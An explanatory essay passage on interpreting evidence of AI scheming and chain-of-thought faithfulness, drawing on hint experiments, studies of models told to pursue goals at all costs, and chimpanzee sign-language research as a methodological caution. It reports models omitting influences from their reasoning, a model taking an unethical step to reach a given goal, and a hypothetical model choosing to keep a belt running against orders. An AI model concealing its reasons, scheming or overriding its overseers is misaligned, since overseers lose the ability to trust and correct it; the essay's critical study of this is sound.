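Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text that researchers call a *chain of thought*. It is tempting to treat this as the model's own account of its reasons. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe a test of whether it is one. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer, such as the answer that a person had supposedly given. The hint frequently made a model switch to the suggested answer. But the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. (These results date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures may be different for current models.)

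Some researchers have taken the omission as an attempt to hide the real reason. That assumes a chain of thought normally records how the model reaches its answer, which others dispute. The people in Nisbett and Wilson's review also failed to mention what had influenced them, and nobody thinks they were all lying. Comparing answers with and without the hint shows that the hint made a difference, but not that the model treated it as a reason. A researcher could test this by telling the model that the source of the hint is nearly always wrong. If the model followed the hint just as often, it would be hard to argue that it was treating the hint as evidence.

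Smith and colleagues think that if a chain of thought plainly states an intention to deceive, researchers can generally take the behaviour as deceptive, at least with current models. But they warn that the lack of such a statement doesn't rule out the intention. The foreman can read the chain of thought of the model at the belt in the same way. A line such as "the order is late, so I will let the belt run" gives him a good lead to follow up, but if he finds nothing unusual, he still has to vary the circumstances.

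Models seem to report their probability estimates more reliably. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, the answer to a single question about the probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success that the researchers got from all the other responses.

### Striking episodes

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". It looked as if she had invented a name, though she may just have signed for the water and then for the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's best-known "sentence" was a string of 16 signs asking for an orange. Terrace suspected that chimpanzees had just learned to keep signing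 until they got what they wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in research on whether AI systems are *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. They criticise this research for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper control conditions and describing models in mentalistic language without good reason. They distinguish between a *capability*, which is what a system can do, and a *propensity*, which is what it tends to attempt. In one study they discuss, researchers instructed a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes took an unethical step to achieve the goal it had been given. This is good evidence of a capability but much weaker evidence of a propensity, since the model was doing roughly what the prompt told it to do.

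A single conversation can be especially misleading because models' responses vary so much. Hägele and colleagues report that when they repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time. Depending on which response a journalist saw, they could have reported that the model was afraid to die or that it didn't mind being disconnected at all.

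Someone more worried about scheming can reply that rare behaviour may still be dangerous. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 runs and customers run it a million times a day, it will do so about 1,000 times a day, whether or not it has a goal of doing harm. Summerfield and colleagues would probably agree, since they say they take the risks seriously and accept that training can give systems goals that nobody intended. A defender of the early studies can add that one well-documented episode is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, and that researchers need such episodes to know what to test for.

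That reply justifies taking precautions after a single episode, but not attributing a goal. Suppose that one day the model at the belt lets it run and writes, "I would rather keep it going." The foreman should disconnect the model from the belt immediately. Before he tells anyone that the model wants the belt to run, he should send it the same message 30 more times, reword its instructions, and check whether it would "rather" keep the belt going when there are no orders to fill.
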